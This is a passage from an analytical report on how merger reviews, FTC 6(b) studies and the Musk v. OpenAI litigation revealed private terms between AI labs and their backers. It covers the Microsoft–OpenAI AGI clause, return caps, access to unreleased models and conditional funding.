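| Microsoft and OpenAI, March 2025 | Not a merger | Influence had not become control | Unused right to appoint a director, dropped in 2023 | What OpenAI had to disclose to Microsoft |

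### The European Union

EU merger law applies only to a "concentration", which generally requires a lasting change in who controls a business. Control means the ability to exercise decisive influence, so the material influence that Microsoft had over OpenAI would not be enough. Companies have to notify the European Commission only if the deal also exceeds turnover thresholds.

The European Commission began looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in January 2024. It soon added the Mistral deal to a wider review of agreements between technology giants and AI developers, as Fortune (2024) reported. By May, EU regulators saw no need to formally investigate the OpenAI partnership because it fell short of a takeover, according to a second Fortune article (2024). The Commission therefore published no merger decision comparable to the CMA's.

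In the Inflection case, the Commission and several national authorities struggled with whether they could act when one company hires most of another's staff, according to the law firm Bird & Bird. Inflection's turnover was too low for EU notification, so the Commission needed national authorities to refer the deal to it. On 3 September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled in *Illumina v Commission* that countries cannot refer mergers that they have no power to review themselves. The countries that had asked the Commission to review the Inflection deal withdrew their requests, and the Commission announced on 18 September that it would not take a decision.

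Article 14 of the EU's Digital Markets Act partly fills the gap left by the turnover thresholds. It requires "gatekeepers", the largest digital platforms, which include Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, to tell the Commission before they complete any concentration involving another digital business, however small. They must summarise the deal and give its value, its rationale, and the companies' turnover and activities. The Commission passes this information to national authorities and publishes a list of the acquisitions each year.

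Article 14 uses the same definition of a concentration as EU merger law. Microsoft would have to report buying a tiny AI company outright, but not investing billions in a lab it did not control. It also would not have to report a computing contract or a licence unless the deal transferred control of a business.

The European Commission published draft merger guidelines on 30 April 2026 to replace those of 2004 and 2008 (Slaughter and May, *New EC merger guidelines*). The draft would extend scrutiny to AI and to minority shareholdings that do not give control, according to Mondaq. This is unlikely to make companies notify more investments, because the guidelines explain how the Commission assesses mergers, while EU legislation determines which mergers it reviews. In June, Anthony Whelan, the Commission's top competition official, said the draft did "not make anything possible that was not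 previously possible" (MLex, 2026). In September, the Commission still described its review of the guidelines as ongoing.

### Germany

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, can review deals that give an investor "material competitive influence", even if the investor does not gain control. Its *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control* found that Microsoft had gained this influence over OpenAI in 2019, or in 2021 at the latest.

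The companies still had no duty to notify. When a deal is valuable but the target has low sales, German law requires notification only if the target also has substantial operations in Germany, and OpenAI had none until 2023. Microsoft invested billions more that year, but the authority did not think this had increased Microsoft's influence. It published this finding in November 2023, shortly before Altman's dismissal led the CMA to look for such an increase, and said it would have to look again if Microsoft's influence grew.

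Britain and Germany both missed the moment when Microsoft gained influence over OpenAI, because OpenAI then had little business in either country. The same could happen with any young lab, since backers tend to invest before a lab has many customers, and size tests based on local business work best once it has them.

Inflection also lacked substantial operations in Germany, because Pi had too few users there. The Bundeskartellamt nevertheless described the deal as a de facto takeover in *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024). It also said the payment exceeded €400 million, the threshold for reviewing deals by value. This gave the public an official minimum for the price, which the CMA had blacked out. The minimum is consistent with the $650 million the press had reported.

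### Merger review as a source of information

A published British merger decision can reveal more than a US filing that stays confidential, and in some ways more than a contract attached to a securities filing. A contract sets out a backer's rights but doesn't show whether the backer has used them. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority read internal documents from both Microsoft and OpenAI, so it could report that OpenAI had consulted Microsoft about working with one of Microsoft's competitors.

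How much the public learns depends on which test decides the case. To judge a backer's influence, the CMA has to study the contracts and how the companies behave. If a deal is too small to qualify for review, the CMA does not need to explain what the contracts allow the backer to do. This is why the CMA said much more about Google's influence over Anthropic than about Amazon's, although Amazon was Anthropic's main cloud provider.

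Redactions also limit what the reviews reveal. Readers can sometimes calculate a redacted amount from published figures, but they cannot recover a redacted contract term this way. The CMA, for example, redacted the amount that Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2021, but published the investments of $1 billion in 2019 and $10 billion in 2023 and a total of $13 billion under the three sets of agreements, so the missing figure must be about $2 billion.

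The decisions also go out of date. When the CMA examined Anthropic, Amazon had invested $4 billion in the lab, whose deals with Amazon and Google have since grown far larger. As with US notification, companies generally do not have to report later changes to their contracts, so the CMA would have to learn of new terms itself before investigating again.

British reviews, like US notices, are not designed to collect safety information. The CMA wanted to know whether a backer could influence a lab's commercial policy, so it had little reason to ask who could use a model before release or what a lab would owe if it delayed the release. It did report that OpenAI decides which models to develop and what research to pursue. But one sentence about the licence is redacted after the words "Neither Party can make OpenAI's models". The missing words might limit who can obtain the models, or might concern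 only how the two companies sell them.

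## What have compulsory orders and lawsuits brought to light?

The CMA could describe how Microsoft behaved towards OpenAI because it had the power to demand internal documents. In the United States, the FTC can demand such documents with a 6(b) order, and a company's opponent in a lawsuit can demand documents relevant to the dispute. Both methods cover emails, board memos and side letters that companies do not normally have to file. They have produced two large disclosures about labs and their backers: the FTC's study of three partnerships, and the evidence in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI and Microsoft.

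### What the FTC demanded

The FTC sent its orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in January 2024. The companies supplied information until September, and staff published their report on 17 January 2025. It covered the three largest such partnerships reported in the press. Microsoft had invested a reported $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion, a total of $24.3 billion.

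Section 6(b) allows the FTC to conduct studies with no specific law enforcement purpose, so it did not have to suspect anyone of breaking the law. It could also ask for much more than a merger notice contains, and it required each company to hand over every agreement in the partnership, including side letters. The CMA learned of Google's side letter with Anthropic only in April 2024, three months after the FTC had explicitly asked for side letters.

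The FTC also required the companies to explain how far each backer influenced its lab, including decisions to launch or discontinue products, set prices, hire staff and grant access to products. It asked for senior managers' documents about exclusivity, privileged access and any limits on a lab's freedom to make its own decisions. It also asked for whatever the companies had given foreign governments in related inquiries, so it could compare the answers.

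A safety authority might ask several of these questions, such as who decides whether to withdraw a model. But FTC staff analysed the answers for effects on competition and published little about how a backer could affect such a decision.

### What the FTC found

Some of the findings confirmed or corrected what the companies had said in public. At least one cloud company had claimed that its investment was separate from the lab's promise to buy computing because different teams handled the two. Internal documents suggested that more than one of the companies saw the investment and the purchase commitment as linked. Documents also showed that some companies had considered that a backer might eventually buy its lab outright, although others were less receptive.

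The labs received discounts on computing that were significantly larger than some publicly advertised ones. Advertised discounts can already be large; Google advertised around 56% off certain AI chips for customers who committed to three years. The FTC did not collect the prices that other large customers had negotiated privately, so it could not tell whether the labs got an unusually good deal.

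The FTC cautioned that consultation rights varied in how much backers had used them and how much the rights could affect a lab's daily business. Influence could also come through shared board members, such as the investor Reid Hoffman, who sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years.

One cloud company said its "core ask" in seeking parity was to receive new models and updates at the same time as others. It also wanted equal features, prices and marketing, and equal pay for the salespeople who sold the models on each platform. A lab that accepted all of this would have little reason to steer customers elsewhere. More than one partnership limited the lab's ability to offer the same benefits to other cloud companies.

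#### Technology, data and staff

The study's most detailed new information was about what backers could learn from labs. They could see specifications for advanced models and the methods for developing, testing and deploying them. Early in one partnership, the backer listed "pretraining algorithmic insights" among the things the two companies might share. Pretraining is the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model, so such insights could save a competitor a lot of money.

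At least one backer could obtain the outputs of its lab's models and planned to train its own models on them. At least one lab also sought, or planned to seek, training data from its backer's products.

In at least one partnership, the companies could place employees in each other's teams for most of their working time. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology and intellectual property. An outsider who read only the licence might therefore underestimate how much a backer was learning. Another document mentioned the risk of backers "cloning" their partners' research.

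Backers also received commercial information. One saw its lab's revenue trends every week. Backers that sold several labs' models on their cloud platforms could also see which ones customers used. At least one cloud company used such data to make business decisions, and the data covered other labs on its platform, including some it had not invested in.

### What staff blacked out

Sections 6(f) and 21(d) of the FTC Act require the agency to protect commercial secrets. To comply, staff left out names and blacked out parts of the text. For example, they reported that one backer could give input to its lab on certain matters, but blacked out what those matters were. They also hid some of the ways the partners shared revenue, and the details that would identify the documents they cited.

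The FTC reported that backers in "multiple" partnerships had access to some of the labs' core technologies. Two of the three partnerships involved Anthropic, so at least one of its backers must have had some access of this kind. This fits the CMA's finding that Amazon could use Anthropic's models in its own services, but it does not show whether either backer could use a model before release.

### The two partial dissents

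All five commissioners voted to publish the report, according to the FTC. Two of them, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, objected to its last main section, on how the partnerships might affect competition. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which Holyoak joined, Ferguson (2025) supported publication because "Congress, state officials, and the public deserve to understand how these partnerships work". But he thought a quick study of three deals could not support broad conclusions about the industry, and advised readers to skip that section or treat it with "tremendous skepticism".

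Staff had largely conceded the point by writing that judging the effect on competition was beyond their report's scope. The objection applies better to Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, who said the report showed how partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they need. Neither dissenter disputed the report's account of the contract terms.

In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), which Ferguson joined, Holyoak also suggested that future work look at a different subject, whether contracts between cloud companies and labs contain terms or design requirements that restrict free speech. A requirement that a model refuse certain requests could be one such term. Officials worried about misuse might want to see the same clause, but to confirm that the restriction is there. What the public learns from a 6(b) study depends on which questions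 the commissioners choose to ask.

### The terms of Microsoft's investments

Musk's lawsuit revealed terms that the FTC could not publish. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. In August 2024 he sued, arguing that OpenAI and its leaders had broken the terms of his donations by turning the nonprofit into a profit-making business. He also accused Microsoft of knowingly helping. The evidence therefore included what Microsoft had received from OpenAI and what Microsoft knew.

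On 15 January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent most of these claims to trial. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reproduces the decision, which gives the size of Microsoft's three main investments and the most Microsoft could earn from each.

| Date | Investment | Maximum return | Return as a multiple | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 times | Microsoft becomes the exclusive cloud supplier and gets an exclusive one-year licence to sell one model |
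| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 times | Microsoft builds more computing capacity and gets wider rights to sell the technology |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6 times | Microsoft builds more capacity and gets wider rights to the intellectual property |

The 2021 figure confirms the amount readers could work out from the CMA's redacted decision. The companies kept this investment private until January 2023, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that read more than 200 documents from the case. Microsoft's shareholders and OpenAI's competitors therefore didn't know about it for almost two years.

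The 2019 licence also restricted OpenAI directly. For the year that Microsoft had exclusive rights to the model, OpenAI could not make it open source.

#### A target or a ceiling?

At the trial in May 2026, Musk's lawyer questioned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that mentioned a $92 billion return on the company's investment in OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) described the figure as a goal, and GeekWire called it a projection. It was probably the ceiling on returns that the press had already reported, because the three maximum returns in the judge's order add up to exactly $92 billion. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero.

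The cap would also have risen. If the 20% annual increase applied only to the 2023 investment, as the order indicates, four increases would have raised the cap on that investment from $60 billion to about $124 billion, and the total to about $156 billion. GeekWire reported that the increase could roughly double the return within four years, which would be true only if it applied to the whole $92 billion. The full contract would show which is right, but the answer no longer affects what Microsoft can earn, because the companies removed the caps when OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

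The evidence also let outsiders compare a public promise with the private terms. In 2019 OpenAI announced that its investors would receive only a "capped return", so that its mission would come first. OpenAI later testified that it had set the total cap "north of $250 billion", and that investors had to reach it before the nonprofit shared in what remained. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote in July 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and doubted that it was much of a constraint.

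#### What has changed since

Other terms that came out in court had also expired by the time of the trial. GeekWire reported in May 2026 that the companies had recently made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and allowed OpenAI to offer all its products through any cloud provider. On the day Nadella testified, the news outlet The Information reported that the new deal capped OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft at $38 billion, a figure that did not come from the court.

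### Microsoft's influence in practice

The CMA found that Microsoft had few formal rights over how OpenAI was run, but an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 shows that one of them was a veto over "Major Decisions". These included changes to the company's structure, payments to its partners, and any merger or dissolution. Such decisions needed the approval of investors who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it.

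A Microsoft executive testified that the company's veto covered OpenAI's plan to become a public benefit corporation, even though Microsoft had "zero voting rights". The veto probably strengthened Microsoft's position in negotiating the October 2025 deal. It does not contradict the CMA's conclusion that Microsoft lacked control, because investors often negotiate vetoes over major changes to protect their money, and such a veto does not let them decide what a company develops or sells.

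Some of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI was informal. Mira Murati, a former OpenAI executive, testified that Sam Altman had told her OpenAI needed to reach a 2022 revenue target of $100 million to keep receiving Microsoft's investment. OpenAI responded by expanding the teams that sold its products. In January 2023 Altman asked Nadella when OpenAI should start charging for ChatGPT, and Nadella replied that sooner was best. Two of OpenAI's own directors had learned of ChatGPT's existence only through social media.

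The messages about OpenAI's board show that Altman asked Nadella and other Microsoft executives about possible new directors while he was negotiating his return in November 2023. Nadella rejected one, and Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, answered "Strong strong no" to another. At trial, Nadella said he had opposed Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors.

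Neither of them joined the board, and OpenAI later appointed someone Nadella had suggested. Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored his advice. The CMA had similarly concluded that Altman consulted Microsoft but did not give it the final say. The messages do not disprove this, but they show that Microsoft used its influence partly to keep people connected with its competitors off the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI.

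### What the court kept sealed

Court evidence is also incomplete. In January the judge granted all the parties' requests to keep material sealed, noting that much of it was irrelevant to the questions then before the court. She said she would reconsider if the parties used the same documents at trial. This helps explain why, in January, the public could read Nadella's objections to candidates whose names did not become public until May.

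The parties also choose which documents to submit. GeekWire pointed out that Musk's exhibits were a partial record, selected to support his claims. They contain a lot about Microsoft's interest in profit because Musk needed to show that Microsoft knew it was helping OpenAI abandon its mission. His case gave neither side much reason to submit evidence about safety testing or how early Microsoft received new models.

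### How the case ended

On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury decided that Musk had sued too late. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit structure. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

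News reports differ on how the jury handled the claim against Microsoft. GeekWire reported that the jury rejected it for the same reason, while Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that the jury did not need to consider it. Either way, the judge then dismissed all the claims tried in May, including this one, according to Dechert (2026), the law firm that represented Microsoft. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because the timing of the lawsuit was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.

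Musk lost, but the documents stayed public. OpenAI had argued in January that he filed some of his claims too late, and the judge left that question for the trial. If OpenAI had won on every claim before the trial, Nadella would probably never have had to name the candidates he opposed.

More evidence could come from a second group of claims, which the judge had set aside and which accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of breaking competition law. *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) reports that Musk won an order in July 2026 that might allow these claims to go ahead, although the judge had been sceptical of them. Exclusivity and access to computing would matter more in a competition case than in a charity case, so the parties would have more reason to put those parts of their contracts in evidence.

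### Evidence from someone else's case

A lawsuit can also reveal information about an AI partnership when neither partner is being sued. In June 2019 Kevin Scott emailed Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft had fallen behind Google in training AI models. Nadella told Hood that the email explained why he wanted to invest in OpenAI. The email became public around the start of May 2024 in the Justice Department's competition case against Google, as Fortune (2024) reported.

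The evidence explained the investment better than Microsoft's announcement had, but it disclosed no contract terms. It became public only because Microsoft's view of Google happened to be relevant to a case about Google's conduct.

### How late the information arrived

The table lists when several events happened and when the public could read about them. The press had reported some of the facts earlier, including the total of Microsoft's return caps.

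| Information | When it happened | When it came out | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's veto over major changes at OpenAI | 2019 | Early 2026 | Exhibits in Musk's case |
| Scott's reasons for investing in OpenAI | June 2019 | About May 2024 | Case against Google |
| Separate return caps on three investments | 2019 to 2023 | January 2026 | Judge's order |
| Names of the board candidates Nadella opposed | November 2023 | May 2026 | Trial testimony |
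| Equal treatment for a backer's cloud in at least one partnership | By September 2024 | January 2025 | FTC study |

The FTC was much faster than the courts, but it could not name the companies. Getting the names through the courts required someone with a reason and a legal right to sue. OpenAI argued that Musk had no such right, but the judge disagreed because Musk was a donor, and California law lets people with a special interest in a charity enforce its terms. A member of the public who only wanted to know what Microsoft had been promised could not have brought the same claim.

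This helps explain why outsiders know more about Microsoft's private dealings with OpenAI than about Amazon's or Google's with Anthropic. Swift and Wilts found that Musk appeared to be the only private litigant to bring a broad competition challenge to the alliances between large technology companies and labs. Anthropic's share sale has since revealed the size of its contracts, but a prospectus does not include the messages in which a lab asks its backer for approval.

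The FTC could provide information more regularly. Section 6(b) allows it to demand annual reports as well as special ones, and its studies of the tobacco industry have continued for decades. It could send the same orders to labs and their backers each year, which would show how the terms of their agreements change. But the commissioners would have to vote for this, and staff would still have to redact the results.

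## Which private terms bear on safety?

Most of the terms made public by filings, regulators and courts concern money. A safety authority would need to see only a small part of these contracts, and would first have to decide which part.

### A test and five kinds of term

A term is relevant to safety if changing it would change who can use a powerful model, or whether a lab can delay, restrict or stop it. If Broadcom charged Anthropic 8% interest on its notes instead of 9%, the same people could use Claude and Anthropic could still withdraw it, so the interest rate isn't relevant to safety. The end date of Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models is relevant, because Microsoft would lose the right to run them if the licence ended next year instead of in 2032.

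A term can pass the test and still make a model safer. For example, a clause that requires a backer to put safeguards on a model passes because deleting it would remove a restriction.

The test is hardest to apply to financial terms. Any term that costs a lab money leaves it slightly less able to afford a delay, so a loose reading would cover every price in the contract. A narrower reading covers a financial term only if it could make the lab lose money for holding back a model, or if it removes a saving the lab would otherwise make by holding back.

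The terms that pass fall into five kinds. In the table, "weights" are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with them and enough chips can run the model.

| Kind of term | What it can change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models or weights | Who can run a model before its release, or without one | Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's internal models |
| Rights triggered by a capability level | Who may use a model once it is powerful enough | The AGI clause |
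| A backer's say over release | When a lab can release a model, and to whom | The joint Microsoft-OpenAI safety board |
| Conditions for withdrawing money or computing | Whether a lab can keep running and improving its models | Amazon's promise of $35 billion to OpenAI |
| Commitments that make a pause costly | How much a lab saves by stopping | Anthropic's minimum spending on cloud services |

### The AGI clause from 2019 to 2024

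The AGI clause has the longest public record of any of these terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most kinds of work at least as well as people. Under the clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. OpenAI, which was controlled by a nonprofit, could then decide who used its most powerful systems without having to license them to Microsoft, its largest backer.

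Outsiders knew from the start that some limit of this kind existed, because when OpenAI announced Microsoft's first investment in July 2019, it said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, followed the wording on OpenAI's website over the years and pointed out that such a contract needs a fairly concrete definition of AGI. The only public definition was in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which described AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and readers could not tell whether the contract used the same words.

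The public could have guessed how the 2019 contract between Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI, but it waited almost seven years to read the definition. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the 36-page contract became public as an exhibit in Musk's case against the two companies. The first exhibits from the trial came out on 29 April 2026, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

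The companies appear to have agreed on a very different definition in 2023. *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of 'AGI'* (Maxwell, 2024) summarises a December 2024 report by The Information, based on documents that OpenAI gave to investors. According to those documents, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The 2019 contract predates the 2023 agreement by four years, so it neither confirms nor contradicts this definition, and the evidence for it is still a press report of leaked documents.

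The reported $100 billion figure fits other evidence. The judge's order in Musk's case shows that Microsoft could earn at most $92 billion from its three main investments, which would account for most of that figure. If the contract defined the threshold by what investors were entitled to, rather than as a fixed sum, the threshold would have started rising in January 2025, along with the cap on Microsoft's largest investment.

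Under the 2019 definition, a system that could do most human jobs would end Microsoft's rights even if OpenAI never sold it. Under the reported 2023 definition, the same system would stay within the licence until it could also earn an enormous profit. Profit is also a poor guide to danger, because a model that could help someone build a weapon might have little commercial value.

*As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) reports that before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would cite one impressive model to declare AGI early and escape the licence. A profit threshold would have made such a declaration harder to justify, which may be why Microsoft wanted one, though neither company has explained the choice.

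Even Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, struggled to find out what it had promised Microsoft. In May 2023 he arranged for his lawyer to visit OpenAI's headquarters and read documents about the relationship. According to The Verge, Musk wrote in a text message that he was concerned Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI".

### The expert panel

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft published new terms. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration that it had reached AGI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified such a declaration.

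The announcement also reversed the clause's main effect, so that reaching AGI would no longer end Microsoft's access to the most powerful models. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run until 2032 and would now include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". These guardrails could matter a great deal to a safety authority, but the announcement does not explain what they are or who decides whether they are adequate.

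A second capability term applied to Microsoft. The company could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be "subject to compute thresholds". The announcement gave no number and stated only that the thresholds were far larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time. The two companies had privately agreed on a limit based on computing scale, a measure that governments also use to regulate AI.

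Outsiders now knew the procedure but not the standard the panel would apply. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that the companies had not disclosed the panel's members, its criteria or its definition of AGI. In a joint podcast, Altman and Nadella made clear that they did not agree on a definition. The leaked profit figure was less than a year old, but the public could not tell whether the panel would use it.

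### From "unchanged" to irrelevant in two months

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding from Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. In a joint statement with Microsoft the same day, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, remained the same, but did not say what the definition was.

Two months later, the companies changed the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) put the percentage at 20. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still ran until 2032 but was no longer exclusive.

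Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, as did Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. They are clearly right about the payments, which no longer depend on AGI. The case is weaker for the other October terms, under which Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. The April announcement doesn't mention those rights, the panel, or the compute thresholds on Microsoft's own models, so AGI may still have some effect under the contract.

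The amendment probably makes it easier for OpenAI to be candid about what its models can do. Under the original terms, declaring AGI would have ended the revenue sharing, so OpenAI had a financial reason to declare it and Microsoft had a reason to dispute the declaration. An outside official would have had to discount what both companies said. But the original clause also had a protective purpose, since it would have kept the most capable systems out of a commercial licence, and nothing in the April announcement replaces that protection.

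The table shows how late each version of the definition or the process reached the public.

| Term | Agreed | Public | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence limited to technology before AGI | July 2019 | July 2019 | OpenAI's announcement |
| Definition based on economically valuable work | 2019 | Spring 2026 | Trial exhibit |
| Definition based on about $100 billion in profits | 2023 | December 2024 | Leak to The Information |
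| Verification by an expert panel | October 2025 | October 2025 | Joint announcement, without the criteria |
| Payments no longer tied to technical progress | April 2026 | April 2026 | Joint announcement |

The companies promptly announced the changes they wanted to publicize, but both definitions became public either against their wishes or at a time they did not choose. The 2019 text became public only after the payments had stopped depending on it.

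### Access to unreleased models

In October 2020 Altman told Musk in a text message that OpenAI had given Microsoft a copy of GPT-3, then OpenAI's most powerful language model, to use in Microsoft's products. He added that OpenAI kept the "autonomy to release our work ourselves". Both companies could therefore offer the model to users, and Microsoft would not necessarily have had to follow a decision by OpenAI to withhold it.

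The forum post *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* argues that if OpenAI had to share every model with Microsoft, its own caution before a release would achieve little, because Microsoft could deploy the model anyway. The post's author later doubted that Microsoft had full access to new models as OpenAI developed them, because Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot without the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had already trained further using human feedback. This evidence is indirect, since Microsoft might have had the better version and chosen not to use it. The author complained that neither company had explained what access Microsoft had.

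The October 2025 announcement disclosed more than any earlier statement, but journalists disagreed about what it meant. It defined "research IP" as the confidential methods used to develop models, and gave "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as an example. Microsoft has rights to research IP until 2030 or the verification of AGI. The article *OpenAI has an AGI problem* concluded that Microsoft could obtain even models meant solely for OpenAI's own use. Nolan read the same passage as denying Microsoft the weights and core design of any research model.

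The disagreement comes from the next sentence of the announcement, which excludes model weights and architecture from research IP but adds that Microsoft "retains these non-Research IP rights". This can be read in at least two ways, and only the contract could settle which is right. One possible reading is that Microsoft may study how an internal model works but may not have its weights. Another is that its rights to weights come from a different part of the licence and might cover internal models too. The second reading better explains why the quoted words were included, but the first makes more commercial sense for OpenAI, which would hardly want to hand over an unfinished model.

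Whether Microsoft can obtain OpenAI's model weights or see only its methods would matter to a safety authority, because a lab's most capable model is often unreleased. If Microsoft can obtain the weights, an inspection of OpenAI's security would cover only one of the places where they could be stolen. If Microsoft can see only the methods, the main concern is that a second company could build a similar model sooner. The FTC's study found that backers in several partnerships could see some core technology, but it did not distinguish access to weights from access to methods.

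Microsoft's right to obtain an internal model does not mean it has one, and the announcement does not show that OpenAI has ever delivered one under these terms.

### A backer's say over release

Microsoft and OpenAI have also reviewed models together before release. In a 2023 statement on its safety policies, Microsoft described a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes the companies established in 2021. A model that crossed an agreed capability threshold would go to the board before its first release or its use in later products. The board's job included finding out what the model could do. Microsoft reported that the board had reviewed several advanced models, including GPT-4.

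The arrangement gave a backer a formal role in deciding whether a model was ready. This could improve safety, since a second company with its own engineers might notice a problem the lab had missed. It could also reduce safety if the backer was in more of a hurry than the lab. Microsoft's description supports neither conclusion. It establishes that the two companies reviewed models together, but not that either could block a release.

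For comparison, when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) about its nonprofit parent's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices in developing and deploying models. OpenAI promised the committee "an effective approval right" through a contract between the nonprofit and the new company. The memorandum is public because the Attorney General demanded conditions before agreeing not to oppose the restructuring.

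The memorandum and the Microsoft licence might conflict. If the committee stopped OpenAI from releasing a model, Microsoft might still have a licence to use it. The October announcement, published the day after OpenAI signed the memorandum, does not explain which would prevail. The companies may have dealt with this in the contract, and a safety authority would want to see how.

Other terms affect release without requiring anyone's approval. The October announcement said OpenAI was "now able to release open weight models that meet requisite capability criteria". Anyone can download the weights of such a model, and the lab cannot take them back afterwards. The word "now" suggests the earlier agreement had restricted such releases. The announcement does not say what the criteria are, so readers cannot tell whether these criteria keep the most dangerous models private or mainly protect products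 that Microsoft sells.

The April 2026 amendment added that OpenAI's products would "ship first on Azure", unless Microsoft could not and chose not to support what the products needed. This could hinder a cautious launch if OpenAI wanted to start with a small group on another company's cloud, but nothing in the announcement prevents OpenAI from delaying a product everywhere.

### Money that a backer can withhold

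Amazon's investment in OpenAI shows that a conditional promise can leave much unclear even after a company files it. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion by the end of March and up to $35 billion later. Under the agreement, which GeekWire read in Amazon's securities filings, Amazon may buy the remaining shares at any time, but two events would require it to do so.

The first is a share sale by OpenAI. Once OpenAI notifies Amazon that it has confidentially filed for one, Amazon must buy the shares within four weeks of the notice or five business days of the public filing, whichever is later. OpenAI submitted a confidential draft in June 2026, so it may already have sent the notice, but Amazon would not have to pay before a public filing.

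The second is a "Mandatory Funding Event", which gives Amazon five business days to pay. Amazon blacked out the definition of the term, the events that could end its obligation, and what would count as a serious breach.

Two days before the announcement, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the later money could depend on a share sale or an AGI milestone. The report was right about both amounts and the share sale, which makes its claim about the AGI milestone somewhat more credible, though nobody can check it. But the parties were still negotiating and could have changed the milestone.

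Altman appeared to deny that the hidden milestone was AGI. He told CNBC that OpenAI was "not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", and GeekWire took this as a sign that the milestone was something else. But his statement does not rule out a payment that Amazon must make when OpenAI reaches AGI, because a deal with such a payment need not end then.

The redaction therefore prevents outsiders from telling whether the term bears on safety. If the milestone is a level of capability, $35 billion for OpenAI would depend on how soon it builds a more powerful system. If the milestone is a sales target or the completion of a data centre, the incentive is an ordinary commercial one. Amazon's obligation expires at the end of 2028, so OpenAI could lose the money by taking too long to reach the milestone, whichever kind it is.

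Amazon's obligation to invest also depends on a second contract, the companies' Joint Collaboration Agreement, which neither has published. If that agreement ends, so does the obligation. The terms on which either side could end the agreement might be the most important condition on the investment, but GeekWire pointed out that the public does not know them.

### Computing that a backer can take back

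In May 2026, after SpaceX agreed to lease its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, Elon Musk posted on X that he reserved the right to take the computing back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*).

If the contract contains such a right, it clearly passes the test, because a backer could use it to stop a model from running. It would also be very unusual for one developer to enforce a private safety rule against another. The right's value would depend on who decides what counts as harm. Willison presumed that Musk would decide, and called the condition a new supply risk for Anthropic. SpaceX develops competing models, so it would not be a neutral judge.

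Nobody has confirmed that the contract contains the condition. Fortune (2026) noted that the condition appeared in a reply on X but not in the formal press release. Euronews (2026) also reported that its inclusion in the agreement was unconfirmed.

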